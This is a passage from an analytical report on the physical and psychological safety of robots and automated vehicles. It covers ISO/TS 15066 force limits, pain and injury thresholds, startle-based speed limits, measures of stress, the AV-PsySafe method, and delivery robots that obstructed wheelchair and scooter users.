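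- **Assuming that the robot will hit the face.** Without a system that can tell which body part is in the way, the engineer has to use the lowest limit for every contact.

The most serious assumption that makes the limits in ISO/TS 15066 too lenient is that a trapped body part can still move. The specification lowers the force limit for sustained contact but does not treat the body part as immobile. Zanella and colleagues find that this matters most for the neck, hands and arms, which are light and would normally be knocked aside.

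ISO's rule uses a constant estimate of the robot's effective mass, but an arm's effective mass changes with its pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues consider the estimate usually too cautious, but too low in some poses. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* adds that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even when the method is followed. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the experimenters ran their robot at 0.5 metres per second because at roughly that speed the predicted force began to exceed 280 newtons in some poses.

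To estimate how much these assumptions reduce the permitted speed, Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, in 20 directions across its whole workspace. Their baseline is the average limit when the controller uses the arm's actual effective mass and nobody can be trapped.

| Body region | Average speed limit | With ISO's constant mass | With constant mass and possible clamping |
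|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 47% |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 57% | 27% |
| Neck | 1.62 m/s | 84% | 18% |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 90% | 14% |

If the controller must also assume that any contact might be with the face, the limit is about 0.10 metres per second everywhere. For most of the body, that is 5 to 7 per cent of the starting speed. In the earlier example, where the robot moves for five seconds of a ten-second cycle, cutting its speed to a tenth would stretch the cycle to 55 seconds. This loss is calculated. Zanella and colleagues did not measure output in a factory, where an arm may be waiting for other machines anyway.

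The percentages are more reliable than the speeds. For a hand, ISO's constant mass and a limit of 280 newtons give a speed of 1.39 metres per second for this arm, but the table implies about 1.99, which corresponds to roughly 400 newtons. This difference doesn't affect the percentages, because the force limit cancels out when one speed is divided by the other.

The model allows a slightly faster blow to the neck than to the chest, because the neck's effective mass is small. Yet the doctors advising Behrens and Pliske ruled out every test on the neck muscle, since a blow there might affect nerves that control vital functions and make a volunteer faint. A limit based on pain does not cover that danger. Keeping robots away from the neck altogether would be sensible, whatever speed the formula gives.

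### Pain or injury?

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, hit volunteers to find better limits. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reported that the Fraunhofer team did not consider the onset of pain a suitable threshold because it would restrict force and pressure so much.

Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work by Behrens and Elkmann in which causing an injury took about three times as much force as causing slight pain. In the model, speed rises in proportion to force, so tripling the force limit would let the 15 kg robot hit a chest at 1.6 metres per second instead of 0.54, and the tissue would have to absorb nine times as much energy.

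There is little evidence from living people for such a high limit. *A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design* describes an earlier set of collision tests by Behrens and Elkmann, with 17 impacts on the left arms of four people. Ethics committees are reluctant to approve experiments that continue until a participant is injured.

Other researchers have therefore used substitutes for people. In *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments*, Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues describe crashing a lightweight robot into a dummy at the German automobile club's crash-test centre, then studying clamping and sharp tools. They start from the injury a collision could cause and work back to how the robot should move. One advantage of this approach, according to Zanella and colleagues, is that the force needed to break a bone varies less from person to person than the force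 that causes pain. But data from dummies, dead bodies and car crashes mostly concern severe injuries and provide little information about how hard a contact must be to cause a bruise.

The limit on contact force could be set at the maximum pain a person can bear, as a compromise. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* reports tests on 40 men at 29 sites on the body. On average, pain began at 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the site, and became unbearable at 90 to 430 newtons, about four times as much. However, a volunteer's ability to bear a painful push once, with a way to end it, does not imply consent to one every day at work.

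Staying near the pain threshold seems to prevent injury very well for healthy people and blunt objects. In Mainz, the plunger left 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, on ten of the 100 participants. But Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, simply assumed that pain comes before mild injury, and Lucas and colleagues write that the link is still not fully explained.

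The best limit probably depends on how often contact happens. If a robot brushes against a worker 20 times a shift, even slight pain each time is too much. If contact would require two separate failures and might happen once in ten years, a harmless bruise could be acceptable for the sake of a faster robot. ISO's contact limits, however, are the same in both cases.

Neither kind of limit covers strain from prolonged deliberate contact, such as guiding a heavy housing by hand all day. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards do not address this overuse.

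### Sharp tools

Limiting a robot's force does not make a blade safe, as the example of the pump-bench robot with a knife showed. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO's data on blunt impacts do not apply to edges or points.

They tested such contacts on pigs' feet, which stand in for human hands. One pendulum held the foot and could swing back like a struck arm. A second pendulum, with an effective mass of roughly 1.4 to 9.5 kg, carried a wedge, an edge or a metal sheet 1.6 millimetres thick and hit the foot at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran 1,080 collisions at two angles.

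| Injury | At 45° | At 70° |
|---|---|---|
| Skin imprint | 154 | 255 |
| Skin cut | 27 | 80 |
| Skin abrasion | 31 | 19 |
| Tendon injury | 1 | 6 |

The steeper blows caused about three times as many cuts as the shallower ones, which scraped the skin more often. Kirschner and colleagues compared the results with earlier experiments and found that glancing contact injured free-moving feet less than head-on contact did. Planning for a head-on blow is therefore usually the more cautious choice for an engineer.

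For each kind of injury, Kirschner and colleagues set an energy limit near the lowest energy at which that injury occurred. An energy limit is more practical than a force limit because a robot can calculate its own energy from its mass and speed, whereas the force also depends on what it hits. But the tests used thawed pig tissue, which can't show swelling or pain, and pig skin can be much thicker or thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand. The results are therefore less useful for deciding exactly how fast a robot may carry a blade near a particular person than for comparing shapes and angles. Covering the blade, or stopping the robot before anyone can reach it, is a better precaution.

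### Who was missing from the sample

DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) calls the 100 Mainz participants "a representative collective". That description is fair for healthy people of working age in Germany, although 40 of the participants were metal workers, a high share even for that population. The men and the metal workers had higher pain thresholds than the others, so a limit based on the whole group gives less protection to a woman who works in an office.

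The study included no children, nobody over 66 and nobody who was ill. DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". This matters little for a robot in a locked factory, but much more for one in a hospital, shop or home.

Age played only a minor role within the Mainz sample. Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff note in *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons* that earlier studies found women and elderly people more sensitive to pressure but disagreed widely about how much. Later robot research has done little to settle the question for women. Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men, the study of bearable pain tested 40 men, and Lucas and colleagues tested only men at their funder's request, to exclude differences between the sexes.

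Results also differ between laboratories. In Mainz, the index finger pad began to hurt at a median peak pressure of 185 newtons per square centimetre. In the study of bearable pain, the highest average for any of the 29 sites was 113, even though all the participants were men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative* also found considerable differences between its results from 37 volunteers and those of other studies, and attributes them to different contact conditions.

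A larger sample would help with most of this, but not for people who feel little pain. Diabetes, for example, can dull sensation in the hands and feet. A robot could injure the finger of someone with dulled sensation before they feel pain, and they might not pull their hand away.

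## What psychological harm can autonomous systems cause?

Autonomous systems can startle people, strain them over months, and leave some with a mental injury after an accident. They can also make people feel unsafe, whether or not they are in danger. These effects last for different lengths of time and need different evidence to establish, though researchers often group them as "stress" or "perceived safety". Experiments show clearly that robots can cause brief fear and discomfort, but the evidence that they cause lasting harm is much weaker.

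### Four different effects

Startle and fear last for seconds or minutes. If the robot arm at the pump bench swings out earlier than expected, the worker may flinch, feel their heart pounding, and then carry on as before.

Strain builds up over weeks or months. A worker may have to keep pace with the machine, watch it constantly, or worry that it will take their job. They may sleep badly and become exhausted, and some eventually develop depression or an anxiety disorder.

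A single accident can cause a mental injury such as post-traumatic stress disorder, in which a person relives the event and avoids reminders of it. It can affect the person the machine hit, a colleague who saw the accident, or the operator who was supposed to be monitoring the machine.

Feeling unsafe is a judgement about danger, and it may be correct. It would be a mistake to reassure someone who feels unsafe beside a robot with a faulty scanner, because the feeling is a useful warning. It is still worth measuring, because it can cause stress if it continues. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021) warn in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, a survey of 114 papers, that this stress can damage health, though less visibly than a collision.

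### Two meanings of "psychological safety"

Robotics researchers often use a definition of psychological safety that Lasota and colleagues published in 2017. As Rubagotti and colleagues quote it, the person must perceive the interaction as safe, and the interaction must not cause "any psychological discomfort or stress" through the robot's motion, appearance, gaze, speech, social conduct or any other attribute.

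Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, had already given the term a different meaning in 1999. She used it for a work team's shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". In such a team, people can admit a mistake or ask a basic question without expecting to be humiliated.

Workers can feel safe around a robot, which is Lasota's kind of psychological safety, without feeling safe to speak up, which is Edmondson's. For example, they may not mind a robot that moves gently but be afraid to criticise their manager. In another workplace, the robot may frighten everyone, but they freely say so. That workplace will probably fix its problem sooner, so Edmondson's kind of safety helps people find failures of Lasota's kind. But a team's high score on a questionnaire about speaking up is not evidence that the robot is harmless.

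Rubagotti and colleagues treat psychological safety as a synonym for perceived safety, which fits only the first half of Lasota and colleagues' definition. A worker may be sure that the robot will never hit them and still find its pace exhausting. Hardly any machine or colleague could meet the second half's standard of causing no discomfort at all, so a practical rule needs some idea of how much discomfort is acceptable.

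### What the measures can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How people say they feel, and whether the feeling is pleasant | Reactions they did not notice or would rather not admit |
| Skin conductance | A rise in arousal within seconds, through sweating | Whether the person is afraid, excited or just gripping something |
| Heart rate | Arousal over the course of a task | Whether fear or physical effort raised it |
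| Cortisol, a stress hormone, usually from saliva | A stress response over tens of minutes, or a changed daily pattern | Which of the robot's movements caused it |
| Behaviour, such as flinching or keeping a distance | What the person did in response to the robot | What the person felt |

Questionnaires are the cheapest of these methods, and many studies use nothing else. In the perceived-safety part of the widely used Godspeed questionnaire, people rate themselves on scales such as "anxious" to "relaxed" and "calm" to "agitated". These scales record an emotional state, which could have causes other than the robot.

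A questionnaire can also give consistent results without measuring what its name suggests. HRI Scale Database's *Psychological Safety Scale* (2024) assesses a questionnaire that Kamide and colleagues designed for humanoid robots. They reported how consistently its items measure the same thing (reliability), but no test of whether that thing is psychological safety (validity).

Physiological measures are attractive mainly because people cannot consciously control their sweat glands, but the measures are hard to interpret. Kulić and Croft, whose experiments Rubagotti and colleagues describe, recorded heart rate, skin conductance and the activity of the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown while people sat near a moving robot arm. They could estimate from these signals how strong an emotion was, at least when it was moderate or strong, but not whether it was pleasant. The frown muscle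 had indicated pleasantness when people looked at pictures, but it did not when they watched a robot. Models later fitted to each individual did better, though a factory would have to calibrate such a system for every worker.

The 114 papers in the survey used heart rate, skin conductance, gaze, muscle activity and breathing, but not cortisol. This is a gap, because cortisol is one of the few measures in the table that could track strain over weeks. Cortisol levels vary a lot with the time of day, sleep and illness, so researchers would need repeated samples from each worker.

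Another option is to let people report discomfort as it happens. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared two ways of doing this with a mobile robot that moved around participants in virtual reality. Feedback that participants gave whenever they chose matched their later questionnaire answers on safety better than feedback the system requested. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback, only one of which had measured perceived safety.

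### Speed, distance and control

Arai and colleagues (2010) measured mental strain in people who shared a workspace with an industrial robot arm. They varied the arm's speed, its distance and whether people received advance notice of its movements, then recorded skin conductance and asked about fear, surprise, tiredness and discomfort. They concluded that the arm should stay at least 2 metres away from people and never exceed 0.5 metres per second. Advance notice also reduced strain significantly. Rubagotti and colleagues, who describe the experiment, do not report the number of participants or the size of the effects.

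These limits would rule out most close work, since nobody can take a part from a robot 2 metres away. They also don't hold for everybody. *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which 40 per cent of participants were comfortable with a wheeled robot closer than 0.45 metres, a distance normally reserved for intimate relationships. Koert and colleagues tested two ways for a robot arm to adapt to 25 people's movements. One group felt safe with the method that slowed the arm's timing, and another group did not.

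The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. Kato and Arai, in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, likewise found that stress rose when the robot approached faster or came closer. They also found that adding voice guidance and a light pointer to written instructions increased stress. A warning before the arm moves may therefore help, while constant guidance may give the operator too much to follow.

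Reducing discomfort need not slow the work down. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning*, had people do a shared task with two versions of a robot. One took the shortest path to its target, and the other planned its path around the person. With the second version,

- people finished the task 5.57 per cent faster
- the person and the robot moved at the same time 19.9 per cent more
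- the robot spent 17.3 per cent less time idle, and the person 2.96 per cent less
- the distance between them was 15.1 per cent greater

The time saving is modest, about 33 seconds on a ten-minute job. Participants also said they felt safer, more comfortable and more satisfied with the robot that planned around them. The experiment cannot show whether they liked that the robot adapted to them or that it kept farther away, because its planning changed both. This hardly matters for a factory, since the same software provides both, but it would matter to a designer who could include only one.

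Control over the robot also makes a difference. In another experiment from the survey, Pollak and colleagues had people work with a robot arm that either ran by itself or waited for them to start each operation. When they started the operations themselves, their heart rates were lower and they felt better able to cope. A start button is a cheap remedy, but it makes the robot wait for the person, and a factory may have bought the robot to avoid such delays.

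### How a fright becomes an injury

A startled worker may involuntarily raise a hand into the robot's path, step back into another machine, or drop a heavy part.

The robot has very little time to respond. If a hand 10 centimetres from the gripper jerks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed used in the separation formula, it arrives in about 0.06 seconds, before the arm in the earlier example has begun to brake.

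The movement can also make a permitted contact too hard. The earlier collision model assumed that the hand was still. With the same 15 kg robot and a free hand, the peak force is about 208 newtons for every metre per second of closing speed, so

- robot at 0.5 m/s, hand still: 0.5 × 208 ≈ 104 newtons
- robot at 0.5 m/s, hand moving towards it at 1.6 m/s: 2.1 × 208 ≈ 437 newtons

ISO's limit for a brief blow to the hand is 280 newtons. Most of the force in the second case comes from the hand, so it is better to avoid startling the person than to slow the robot after the startle, which would do little to reduce the force.

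Kirschner and colleagues studied how people react when a robot arm approaches them. They seated 29 people at a tablet and gave them a quiz to occupy them while the arm moved about 44 centimetres away. Occasionally the arm approached at 0.25 to 1 metre per second and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two people then checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinking, a jerk of the shoulders or a frozen posture, and their judgements agreed closely.

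From the results, Kirschner and colleagues drew up a speed limit meant to keep such reactions to at most 15 per cent of approaches. For a distance *d* in metres, the limits they tested follow the line

*v* = 0.03 + 1.5*d* metres per second

Kirschner and colleagues tested a rule that makes a robot move at the lowest of three speeds: the one its task calls for, the one that avoids injury in a collision, and the one that avoids startling the person. They tested it on 11 people.

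| Distance from the tablet | Speed limit | Reactions, first rater | Reactions, second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues count this as a success at five of the six distances, but by the first rater's figures it succeeded at only four, because 19 per cent is over the limit. The rule clearly failed at the closest distance, where the arm stopped about 4 centimetres from people's fingertips. Even at 3 centimetres per second, a quarter to a half of these approaches caused a reaction. Moving slowly does not seem to be enough on its own to prevent reactions when a robot almost touches someone who is busy with something else.

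The percentages probably overstate the danger of injury, because the raters also counted raised eyebrows and widened eyes, which would not bring a hand closer to the robot. A count of arm and trunk movements alone would be more useful to a safety engineer.

People get used to a robot quickly. In the experiment with 29 people, the first approach caused many more reactions than the later ones, and Kirschner and colleagues left it out when they calculated how often people reacted. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) reports follow-up work in which habituation had a significant effect on these reactions, but age, gender, profession and anxiety about technology did not. A short introduction to the robot is therefore a sensible precaution for new workers. A speed limit based on people who have already seen the robot move could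 be too high for visitors or pedestrians who are encountering it for the first time.

### Does the strain last?

Most studies of people working with robots are too short to show what psychological harm the robots cause, and few involve workers. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies with 1,031 participants. Only 61 participants were identified as workers, and only two studies took place in real workplaces. The review links stress and anxiety to the robot's speed and closeness, difficult tasks and worries about job security. It also reports that cobots can relieve physical fatigue and increase job satisfaction.

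An hour-long study with students can show that a robot is unpleasant to work beside, but the students' jobs do not depend on working with it, and they do not have to return the next day. Workers might find the experience worse because they cannot leave, or better because they get used to it.

*Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) used national records to match Norwegian firms' robot imports with their workers' doctor-certified sick leave from 2003 to 2018. It compared workers at firms that had just bought their first robot with workers at firms that bought one at least five years later, and followed both groups from three years before the purchase to four years after it. Robots added about 1.7 days of sick leave a year, an increase of 14 per cent. Workers with routine tasks had the largest increase, at nearly five days.

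Much of the extra leave was for muscle and joint problems. Leave for psychological diagnoses, which had previously averaged 1.24 days a year per worker, rose by 0.18 days, but this increase was not statistically significant. The study's margin of error runs from a fall of 0.04 days to a rise of 0.40, so the data are consistent with both no change and an increase of nearly a third.

The study could miss psychological harm for two other reasons. It followed only workers who stayed at the same firm, so its main results leave out anyone who found the robots unbearable and resigned. It also counted only strain that led a doctor to certify sick leave. Most of these robots probably worked inside cages, as Umblijs and Østbakken point out. Any mental effect would then come mainly from a faster pace, changed tasks or fear of losing one's job, and much less from working near a moving arm.

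*Industrial robots and worker health in China* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) found that mental health among manufacturing workers declined where robot use increased. The study matched a national survey that ran from 2010 to 2022 with estimates of how many robots each region had. Workers outside manufacturing had better mental health where there were more robots. Health insurance reduced the harm, while household registration restrictions, which limit many rural migrants' access to welfare, made it worse.

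Both findings fit an explanation based on job insecurity, since a robot that threatens one worker's job may create demand for another worker. But Yuan and Wang measured how common robots were in a region, not whether a worker had ever been near one. Workers can be distressed by a robot that their factory has not yet bought. That distress is real, but it falls outside Lasota and colleagues' definition. Gentler robot movement would not relieve it, though retraining or a guarantee of employment might.

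Laboratory studies put people close to robots, but only for an hour or so. The national studies last for years but include few people who work closely with robots. Together they make a reasonable case that robots can harm some workers' mental health through job insecurity and changes in their work, but they do not show that working beside a robot causes lasting mental illness. Researchers could test whether it does by following the same workers from before a cobot arrives until a year or two afterwards, including those who leave their jobs, and comparing them with workers at similar plants without one.

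### Mental injury after an accident

Even less evidence exists on the psychological effects of accidents in which a robot or an automated car injures someone. The Ohio insurance claims that Suresh and colleagues studied contain hardly any mental health diagnoses, but claims are a poor way to detect a condition that may appear months after the accident. A coworker who saw the accident but was not hurt might never file a claim.

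Serious accidents can cause post-traumatic stress, so accidents with robots probably can too. The machine's autonomy might make the psychological harm worse if the survivor has to return to work beside a machine whose behaviour nobody can fully explain, but this is an open question. Clinicians already have suitable tools, including the Impact of Event Scale, which measures distress after a particular event, and the Kessler 10, which measures general distress. Investigators could offer both to victims and witnesses a few months after an accident, at little cost.

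### AV-PsySafe

These clinical scales measure harm that has already happened. *AV-PsySafe* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for engineers to look for psychological risks while they are designing an automated car. It defines psychological safety as the absence of unacceptable psychological risk from using or misusing the car's autonomy, where risk combines the probability and severity of psychological harm, as in ordinary safety engineering. Because this definition allows some risk, it is more workable than a ban on all discomfort, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

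Engineers rate each hazard in three ways:

- **Severity** depends mainly on how long the effect lasts. S1 is short-term, such as a racing heart. S2 is medium-term, such as psychological strain. S3 is long-term, such as depression or an anxiety disorder.
- **Exposure** runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high) and stands for the probability of being in a situation where a failure could do harm.
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (simple) to C3 (difficult or impossible). It covers both the car's ability to prevent the harm, for instance by explaining itself in time, and the person's ability to cope.

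The three ratings determine a Psychological Safety Integrity Level, or PsySIL, which sets how strictly the designers must deal with the hazard. Sirgabsou and colleagues adapted it from the levels that carmakers use for physical safety. Their table is equivalent to adding up the ratings. A total of 7 gives PsySIL A, the least strict level; 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A total below 7 gets no level.

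One example is a driver's first trip in a Level 4 car on a motorway. When another vehicle merges from the right, the car moves left to make room, but a brake fault makes it swerve from side to side. The alarmed driver asks to take over. The car does not hand over control, completes the manoeuvre and displays a message about the brakes that is too vague to understand in the time available. It swerves again when it moves back into its lane, but nobody is hurt.

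Sirgabsou and colleagues rate exposure as high (E4), because lane changes are common, and severity as moderate (S2). They rate controllability as simple (C1), because the driver or the car had several manoeuvres to choose from. These ratings add up to 7 (4 + 2 + 1), which corresponds to PsySIL A.

The controllability rating is hard to accept, because the driver asked for control, did not get it, and could not understand the explanation. In terms of the driver's state of mind, that seems much closer to C3, which would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, or PsySIL C. Changing this one disputed judgement moves the example two levels, so different engineers could easily rate the same car differently.

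The example also shows that psychological and physical safety can conflict. Sirgabsou and colleagues include among their goals that the car must comply with a request to take over. Yet they recognise that the car may have refused because the driver would not have had enough time to handle the situation. In that case, complying might relieve the driver's fear but cause a crash. They leave such trade-offs to a separate analysis. A clear message that the car will hand over control once it has finished changing lanes would avoid part of the conflict, though a terrified driver might not believe it.

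Another problem is that the method counts loss of trust as a harm. A driver who trusts a car less after its brakes malfunction is right to do so, and a designer should not try to prevent that. The method also assumes that the user has no more than moderate anxiety and no earlier trauma involving such a car, which excludes some of the people most likely to suffer.

The single invented scenario shows that engineers can fill in the table and that doing so raises useful questions about warnings and refused requests. It does not validate the method, and Sirgabsou and colleagues do not claim that it does. To validate the levels, researchers would have to check whether independent teams give the same hazard the same rating and whether hazards with higher ratings cause more distress.

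### Should safety standards cover psychological harm?

Martinetti and colleagues (2021), in *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that safety standards should cover psychological harm. They say robots now work closely enough with people to cause fear, inattention, depression and burnout, while the standards for industrial and collaborative robots deal almost entirely with collisions. Fear and fatigue can also lead to unsafe behaviour, so a standard that leaves them out may also fail to prevent physical injuries.

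ISO and its sister body IEC publish a guide for people who write safety standards, and they have dropped the word "physical" before "injury" from its definition of harm. According to Martinetti and colleagues, this was partly to allow a broader reading that includes unreasonable psychological stress. ISO's draft machinery standard keeps the word. The EU's new machinery regulation goes further than the guide and requires manufacturers to address psychological stress that may arise from interacting with a machine.

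The argument against certifying systems for psychological harm is that such harm is too subjective. A laboratory can measure a robot's force repeatedly and get nearly the same result, but the same movement can frighten one person and bore another, and may bore the first person too a week later. A manufacturer could fail a test because the volunteers had recently seen an alarming film about robots. Martinetti and colleagues acknowledge that designers have no common guidelines for psychosocial safeguards and no agreed way to verify that they are sufficient.

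The subjectivity of psychological harm does not rule out setting limits on it, because pain is subjective too. The Mainz volunteers' pain thresholds varied widely, but ISO still turned them into pressure limits that engineers can test. Kirschner and colleagues similarly chose a 15 per cent limit for startle and converted it into a speed. Hamad and colleagues propose adding such limits to a robot's physical safety functions, aiming to certify the whole system.

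This approach works better for startle than for strain. Startle quickly follows something the robot does, so a standard could limit how fast a robot approaches someone's hands, or require a signal before it moves. An inspector could check either rule without asking people how they feel. Setting the limits would require much better data than a test on 11 people, and probably separate figures for people who have never encountered the robot.

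Strain depends heavily on how many parts an hour the factory demands, who can stop the robot and whether jobs are at risk. The manufacturer controls none of these, so a certificate issued before delivery could provide little information about them. Employers are better placed to deal with strain, and could give workers an established survey such as the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, which Martinetti and colleagues discuss, before the robot arrives and at intervals afterwards. Workers would answer more honestly if they were confident that nobody would punish them for complaining, which is psychological safety in Edmondson's sense.

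## What happens when a robot breaks a social norm?

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, such as keeping a polite distance from strangers. A robot that breaks one often causes only brief irritation. But people rely on norms to predict what others will do, to feel respected and to share space fairly. Breaking a norm can therefore cause a collision, frighten or humiliate someone, or keep them from reaching a place they need to go.

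### Kinds of norm

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models understand norms in physical settings, uses seven categories of norms: safety, privacy, personal distance, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication. A shorter list covers most of the trouble that robots cause.

| Norm | What people expect | How a robot might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal distance | Strangers leave some room if they can | It stops right behind someone waiting for a lift |
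| Right of way | People keep to one side and leave ramps and doors clear | It waits on a dropped kerb while a wheelchair user crosses towards it |
| Politeness | Nobody interrupts without a reason | It announces a delivery while a nurse is talking to a patient |
| Privacy | Nobody looks into or records private places | It films through an open bedroom door |
| Moral rules | Nobody threatens or degrades another person | It carries a knife, blade first, towards a cook's back |

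Norms can conflict. In one of Rezaei and colleagues' examples, a hiker is stuck in mud. A companion who thinks only of safety would keep away, but the norm of cooperation requires them to help.

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) ranks the strength of conventions, norms and laws by how people punish a breach. People may scoff at someone who ignores the convention of walking on the right, while someone who breaks a norm by wearing shoes in a Hindu temple may have to leave. Breaking a law carries formal penalties. The usual way of correcting small breaches does not work on a robot, because scoffing at it achieves nothing unless the complaint reaches the company that runs it.

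### Norm violations, faults and offences

A norm violation is behaviour that people in the situation find unacceptable. A technical fault is a failure of the machine to do what its designers intended, and an offence is behaviour that the law forbids. A single event can be only one of these or all three.

A robot that stands too close to people at a lift may be working as its designers intended, and it breaks no law. In 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots crowding the pavement, which also looked inconsiderate, but the operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

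The remedy depends on why the robot broke the norm and whether it also broke the law. An engineer can repair a fault, but if the robot behaved as intended, its designers have to change the design. Regulators can act on an offence, but they have much less power if the robot broke only a social norm.

### How a breach leads to harm

A robot that breaks a social norm can cause a collision. Suppose a person walking at 1.6 metres per second meets a robot moving at 1 metre per second in a corridor where everyone keeps right. When they are 2.6 metres apart, they have one second to avoid each other. If the person steps to their right and the robot steers to its left, both end up on the same side of the corridor.

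In Yang, Liu and colleagues' *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (2026), 96 people played 3,456 rounds of a computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both approached the same crossing. Each started with 50 points and lost some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crossed first got 50 more. If they collided, both lost all their points, and the vehicle lost a further 100 and the pedestrian 150.

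Yang and colleagues measured how uncertain the outcome was at each moment by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the estimated probability of each outcome. If each player is equally likely to cross first, *H* is 1 bit. If one has a 95 per cent chance, it falls to about 0.29 bits. In the best rounds, the entropy dropped quickly because one player plainly yielded. In rounds that ended in a collision, it stayed high until late. This fits the idea that people stay safe by making their intentions clear early, although two stubborn players could produce both the uncertainty and the crash.

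In *Doing Right by Not Doing Wrong in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Londoño, Röfer and colleagues (2022) warn that robots can make people feel disrespected, rejected or humiliated as well as unsafe. Bodily measures such as skin conductance cannot identify humiliation, so researchers have to ask people what the robot's behaviour meant to them.

A robot can shut someone out of a space by standing still. Girma (2020) describes meeting a delivery robot while walking with a guide dog. The robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. Many pedestrians would have walked round it, but nobody had trained the dog to deal with robots. A stationary robot meets every limit on speed, force and pressure in the earlier sections, and an injury database would not normally record someone who had to turn back uninjured.

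### What the experiments found

Much of the research on norms concerns personal distance. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz cite work showing that people generally prefer a robot to approach from the front, and a 2012 experiment by Sardar, Joosse and colleagues on how people compensate when a robot enters their personal space. People compensate by restoring the lost distance in some other way, such as stepping back, leaning away or avoiding eye contact. A step back that is harmless in a laboratory may take someone into the road on a narrow pavement.

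How people respond to a robot can depend as much on the setting as on the robot. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes how hospital staff responded to an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the maternity wards fitted it into their work and social life. On the medical wards, where corridors were busy and cluttered and staff had little tolerance for interruptions, people resented the robot and resisted using it. The study was observational and the wards differed in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one norm. But it does show that a robot's good reception on one ward is weak evidence of how it will be received on another.

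People sometimes like a robot more when it makes mistakes. In *To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig et al., 2017), 45 people answered questions from a small humanoid robot and then built with Lego at its request. The robot made planned mistakes with some participants and none with others. People liked the faulty robot significantly better, but their ratings of its intelligence and human-likeness did not differ significantly. They often laughed or shifted their gaze when it did something unexpected.

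This finding does not apply to dangerous settings. A mistake with Lego delays the task by a few seconds and may be funny, but nobody would like a robot that drove a screw while a worker's hand was still in the clamp. Mirnig and colleagues also measured liking, not safety. Liking may even make people less safe, because someone who finds a clumsy robot endearing may forgive it, stand closer and not report the fault.

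### Delivery robots in the way

In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh. A Starship delivery robot was blocking the dropped kerb she needed and did not move as the walk signal ended. In her account, part of which appears on the site of the disability journalism centre NCDJ (2019), the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway. She called the encounter "dangerous, and dehumanizing".

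This one breach put her in danger from the cars and also made her panic and feel degraded, even though the robot never touched her.

TribLive, a local news outlet, reported that the robots were withdrawn after Ackerman described the incident on Twitter. According to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, the university paused testing, resumed it after Starship adjusted the software, and declared the service operational the following January. Starship therefore had a remedy within months, but only after a wheelchair user discovered the problem in traffic.

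A similar conflict occurred in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025, this time on video. Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter when a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly moved into his path. It then stopped abruptly, and he hit it while accelerating to get round it. He said his scooter had malfunctioned since. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes him saying the robot's movement "seemed really intentional".

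Serve gave almost the opposite explanation. The company said that its system for predicting what pedestrians will do and yielding to them had impeded him instead, and that the robot then came to a full stop, its fail-safe state, because it detected someone close by. The robot seems to have applied a norm badly. Its fail-safe was also based on the assumption that the robot was the one about to run into somebody. A sudden stop gives little protection to a person who is already steering around the robot and expects it to keep moving.

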